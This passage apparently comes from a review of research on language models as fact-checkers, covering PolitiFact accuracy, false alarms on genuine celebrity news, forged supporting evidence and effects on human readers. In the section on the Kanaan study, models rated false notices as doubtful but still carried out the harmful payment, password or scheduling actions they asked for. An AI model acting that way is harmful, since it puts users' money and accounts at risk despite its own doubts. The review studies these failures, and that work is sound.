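Declining to answer can't explain the models' low scores from memory, because they were often wrong when they did answer. When GPT-4o chose one of the six ratings, it was right 41% of the time, averaged over the ratings. The figure for o1, which had the best score from memory, was 44%.

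The rating scale makes the models look less accurate than they are. A model that calls a "pants on fire" claim "false" gets no more credit than one that calls it "true". Even GPT-4o with search and curated evidence correctly labeled only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, but at least 93% of the claims with each other rating. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false.

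Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot and Google's not at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may hardly have used its search tool. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. That works for an old claim, but not for a story that no fact-checker has looked at yet. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a stricter test on 3,000 PolitiFact claims, which removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results. According to DeVerna and colleagues, accuracy in that test ranged from 0% to 86%, depending on the rating, even with search.

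The curated evidence raised scores by 233% on average, but it made the task much easier. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise PolitiFact's articles, then gave each model the summaries, usually six, that best matched the claim. In 98% of cases, these included the summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model mostly had to find the right summary and copy the rating.

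DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their test can't separate the two, because the summaries they gave the models included verdicts, which a model can copy without reasoning about the evidence. A better test would use the same summaries with the verdicts removed.

The models were also poor at detecting when the right article was missing. The prompt included an instruction to answer "not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant. The models often gave a rating anyway, and many of their "not enough information" answers came when the right article was there. Only 2% to 4% of the claims lacked their article, so this had little effect on the scores. It would matter much more for breaking news, where the right article usually doesn't exist.

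All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably know more and search better.

### Genuine news that models call fake

A model can also answer every question and still mislead readers about real journalism. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four models 1,800 genuine articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news. Of these, 1,421 were entertainment gossip, such as a report that Katy Perry and Orlando Bloom were on holiday together. The other 379 were hard news, such as the toxicology report on the musician Prince. The models saw only the text and had to answer "real" or "fake".

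| Model | Entertainment news called fake | Hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 would tell someone who checked 100 genuine celebrity stories that 21 of them were fake.

A model that called every article real would never raise a false alarm, so the low false-alarm rates for Claude and Gemini don't prove that they are good at this task. Lai reports results on fake articles only for DeepSeek, which identified 51% of 347 fake entertainment stories. DeepSeek also rejected about one in six genuine celebrity stories.

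These rates are also far below the rate in the forecasting study, where models called 46% of genuine passages fabricated. The age of the news probably explains much of the difference. GossipCop's articles are years old, so the models may remember the events, while the forecasting study used news from after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

Lai tested whether the gossipy style caused the false alarms by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles as hard news. DeepSeek then called 5 of them fake, the same number as before, and GPT-5.2 called 16 fake, up from 11. Style alone doesn't seem to explain the false alarms, although the rewrites were about 40% shorter, and the loss of detail may have made them less convincing.

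The models' stated reasons suggest another explanation, that some false alarms may be abstentions that the forced choice turned into wrong verdicts, as with the logic puzzles. Lai sorted 85 false alarms by the reason the model gave. In 29, the reason was that a claim about someone's private life is impossible to verify. In 21, it was that entertainment journalism in general is untrustworthy. The model gave both reasons in 6 cases and neither in the remaining 29.

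#### The effect of other prompts

Lai tried four alternatives to the neutral prompt. The GPT-5.2 test used 44 genuine articles. Under the neutral prompt, the model called 33 of them fake and 11 real.

| Change to the prompt | False alarms corrected, of 33 | New false alarms, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder that public records and other sources can often confirm celebrity news | 2 | 8 |
| An instruction to pick out the factual claims and judge only those | 0 | 3 |
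| Both of these | 1 | 7 |
| The role of a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism | 3 | 7 |

Every change left GPT-5.2 with more false alarms. The sample is too small to estimate how much harm each one did, but nothing in it suggests that any of them would help.

The fact-checker role worked much better on DeepSeek. To separate the role's effect from changes that happen anyway, Lai first reran the neutral prompt on the 249 genuine entertainment articles DeepSeek had called fake. DeepSeek now called 94 of them real, even with the temperature at zero. The fact-checker role then corrected 77 of the remaining 155, or about half.

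The role did not make DeepSeek noticeably more likely to accept fake stories, since it still identified 54% of them. But the only genuine articles Lai tried it on were ones DeepSeek had already got wrong. The role could also have caused new false alarms among the 1,172 that DeepSeek had got right, as it did with GPT-5.2.

### Plausible text and invented evidence

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may find false stories harder to spot when another model has written them. Models rated the credibility of texts from 1 to 7. In archived material, they rated credible news 2.1 to 2.4 points higher than claims that fact-checkers had found false. They rated genuine information only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than new text generated by language models.

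However, most of the generated text wasn't false. The researchers had asked for misleading stories and kept the ones that another model rated credible and worth sharing. People who checked 150 of these judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false. Even a good fact-checker should rate such text nearly as highly as genuine information. Kanaan and colleagues accept that the comparison doesn't measure how well models detect falsehoods.

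Their other experiment used 196 deliberately false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedule changes. Five models first rated each notice, and then a user asked them to act on it with simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars. Even when models had rated a notice 3 or lower out of 7, they carried out the harmful action in between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of cases. Gemini refused every false request for money or passwords, but it followed 48% of the notices about schedules and procedures, despite giving them an average rating of 1.7.

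As in the forecasting study, models often carried on with the task despite their doubts. Asking for a rating first helped, and harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the researchers left it out. A warning about false information also helped, cutting Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it reduced Gemini's correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

#### Polished evidence for false claims

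A forger can also supply evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, from obvious falsehoods to subtle distortions, and then invent evidence for them. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, a second looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts. Other models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the subtle distortions:

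| Model | Claim alone | With draft evidence | With polished evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Across all the models and all three kinds of claim, the polished evidence raised belief by an average of about 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The average increase was 93%, but this percentage can mislead because the scale starts at 1. A model that moves from 1 to 2 has doubled its score but still disbelieves the claim. For subtle distortions, the evidence took every model in the table from disbelief to belief. For obvious falsehoods, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.19 to 2.86, just below the midpoint.

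The unpolished drafts hardly changed the models' ratings, so the models didn't accept just any evidence. Human experts found 89.5% of the polished evidence credible, and it isn't clearly a mistake to believe a claim more when there is good evidence for it and no way to check that evidence. Someone who pastes a forged article into a chatbot without search puts the model in the same position, because the only evidence it has comes from the forger.

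The change in belief also affected the models' advice. Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?", and the false evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations, often from cautious to potentially harmful.

They also tried a defence in which another model reads the evidence first and adds a note about what the evidence is meant to make the reader believe. With notes from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's average rating of the subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But their main results cover only false claims. Honest evidence is also meant to persuade, so the same notes might lower a model's ratings of true stories.

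### What readers did with ChatGPT's fact-checks

People increasingly see such verdicts. Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* cites Pew Research Center surveys in which one in five American teenagers regularly got news from chatbots.

Before the PolitiFact study, some of the same researchers tested how ChatGPT's fact-checks affect readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Each group was divided into four: some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could click to see those fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks written by a person.

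The fact-checks came from ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, in early 2023. The researchers asked it whether each headline was likely to be true and sorted the replies into "true", "false" and "unsure". ChatGPT gave a true or false verdict on 63% of the headlines (its coverage), and 84% of those verdicts were correct (its selective accuracy). It identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones.

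The next table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks with people who saw none:

| Headline | ChatGPT's reply | Number of headlines | Change in the share of people who believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | 3 | No significant change |
| True | "Unsure" | 13 | No significant change |
| True | "False" | 4 | Down 12.8 points |
| False | "False" | 18 | No significant change |
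| False | "Unsure" | 2 | Up 9.1 points |

Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The gap between the share of true headlines people believed and the share of false ones they believed shrank by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance. With human fact-checks, the gap grew by 18 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines.

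The human fact-checks always gave a clear, correct verdict and indicated whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers also collected readers' responses to them about a year later, in 2024. The comparison may only show that a fact-checker who confirms all 20 true headlines is more useful than one who confirms 3, so it doesn't show that readers trust people more than software.

The result for "unsure" replies to false headlines is the most relevant to refusals, but it rests on only two headlines. People were also 9.8 points more willing to share those two. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often began with words like "It is possible that" before explaining that it had no information. Some readers may have taken that opening as mild support for the headline. The experiment didn't test replies that opened with "I have no information about this", which might have had a different effect.

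When ChatGPT correctly called a false headline false, people who chose to see the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who chose not to. Those who chose to see it may have clicked mainly on headlines they already believed and then ignored the answer, so this doesn't mean that the fact-checks misled them.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

A conversation can change minds more than a short note under a headline. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterward, they judged the items again and then judged new ones on their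 own.

Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher after the conversations than before. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations.

The study measured this benefit only on items the chatbot had judged correctly. The researchers tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the 6 it misjudged. If people follow a mistaken chatbot as readily as a correct one, it would have led many of them to the wrong answer on those six. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT called them false, which suggests that some people would follow a mistaken chatbot.

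The benefit disappeared when people had to judge new items without the chatbot. Their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of the decline came from fake items they now accepted as real. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to rely on the chatbot and stopped looking closely.

Using the chatbot may have made people worse at spotting fake news, but the study had no comparison group that did the same tasks without it. Tiredness or boredom could also have lowered people's accuracy at the end of a session. When they judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. The results show fairly clearly that people did not learn to spot fake news from these conversations, but they are much weaker evidence that the chatbot made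 people worse at it.

### Whether withholding a verdict is harmless

Whether a missing verdict does harm depends on what the reader would have seen instead. In the headline experiment, an "unsure" reply to a true headline had no clear effect on belief compared with no fact-check, but it left belief much lower than a correct fact-check did. The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points, while a wrong "false" from ChatGPT lowered it by 12.8 points.

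These figures allow a rough estimate of *c*, the cost of a refusal relative to an error. For a true headline, replacing a right verdict with a wrong one lowers belief by 15.6 + 12.8 = 28.4 points. Replacing it with an "unsure" that has no effect lowers belief by 15.6 points, so

*c* = 15.6/28.4 = 0.55.

On that estimate, the cautious System A from the earlier example would be only slightly better, since it is better only when *c* is below 0.6. The estimate is crude because it combines different headlines and fact-checks from different years. It also assumes that a correct verdict from a chatbot helps as much as one from a person. The results for the three true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed suggest that it may help less, in which case refusals would also do less harm.

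A refusal can still be the best reply. While building their chatbot, Rani and colleagues tried GPT-4o with three prompts. When it had only the headline, it declined to judge 71% to 93% of the items, and every verdict it did give was wrong. With search results for the headline, it declined at most 21%, and at least 83% of its verdicts were right. The test used only a handful of items, but it suggests that giving GPT-4o search results works better than pressing it to answer without evidence, which would have produced errors.

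A chatbot can also help readers reach their own verdict instead of giving them one. In the four-week study, people whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to be better afterwards at spotting fake items on their own (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse during the conversation. This could be a coincidence, because the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and the result was only just statistically significant. A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives verdicts, one that only asks questions, or no chatbot.
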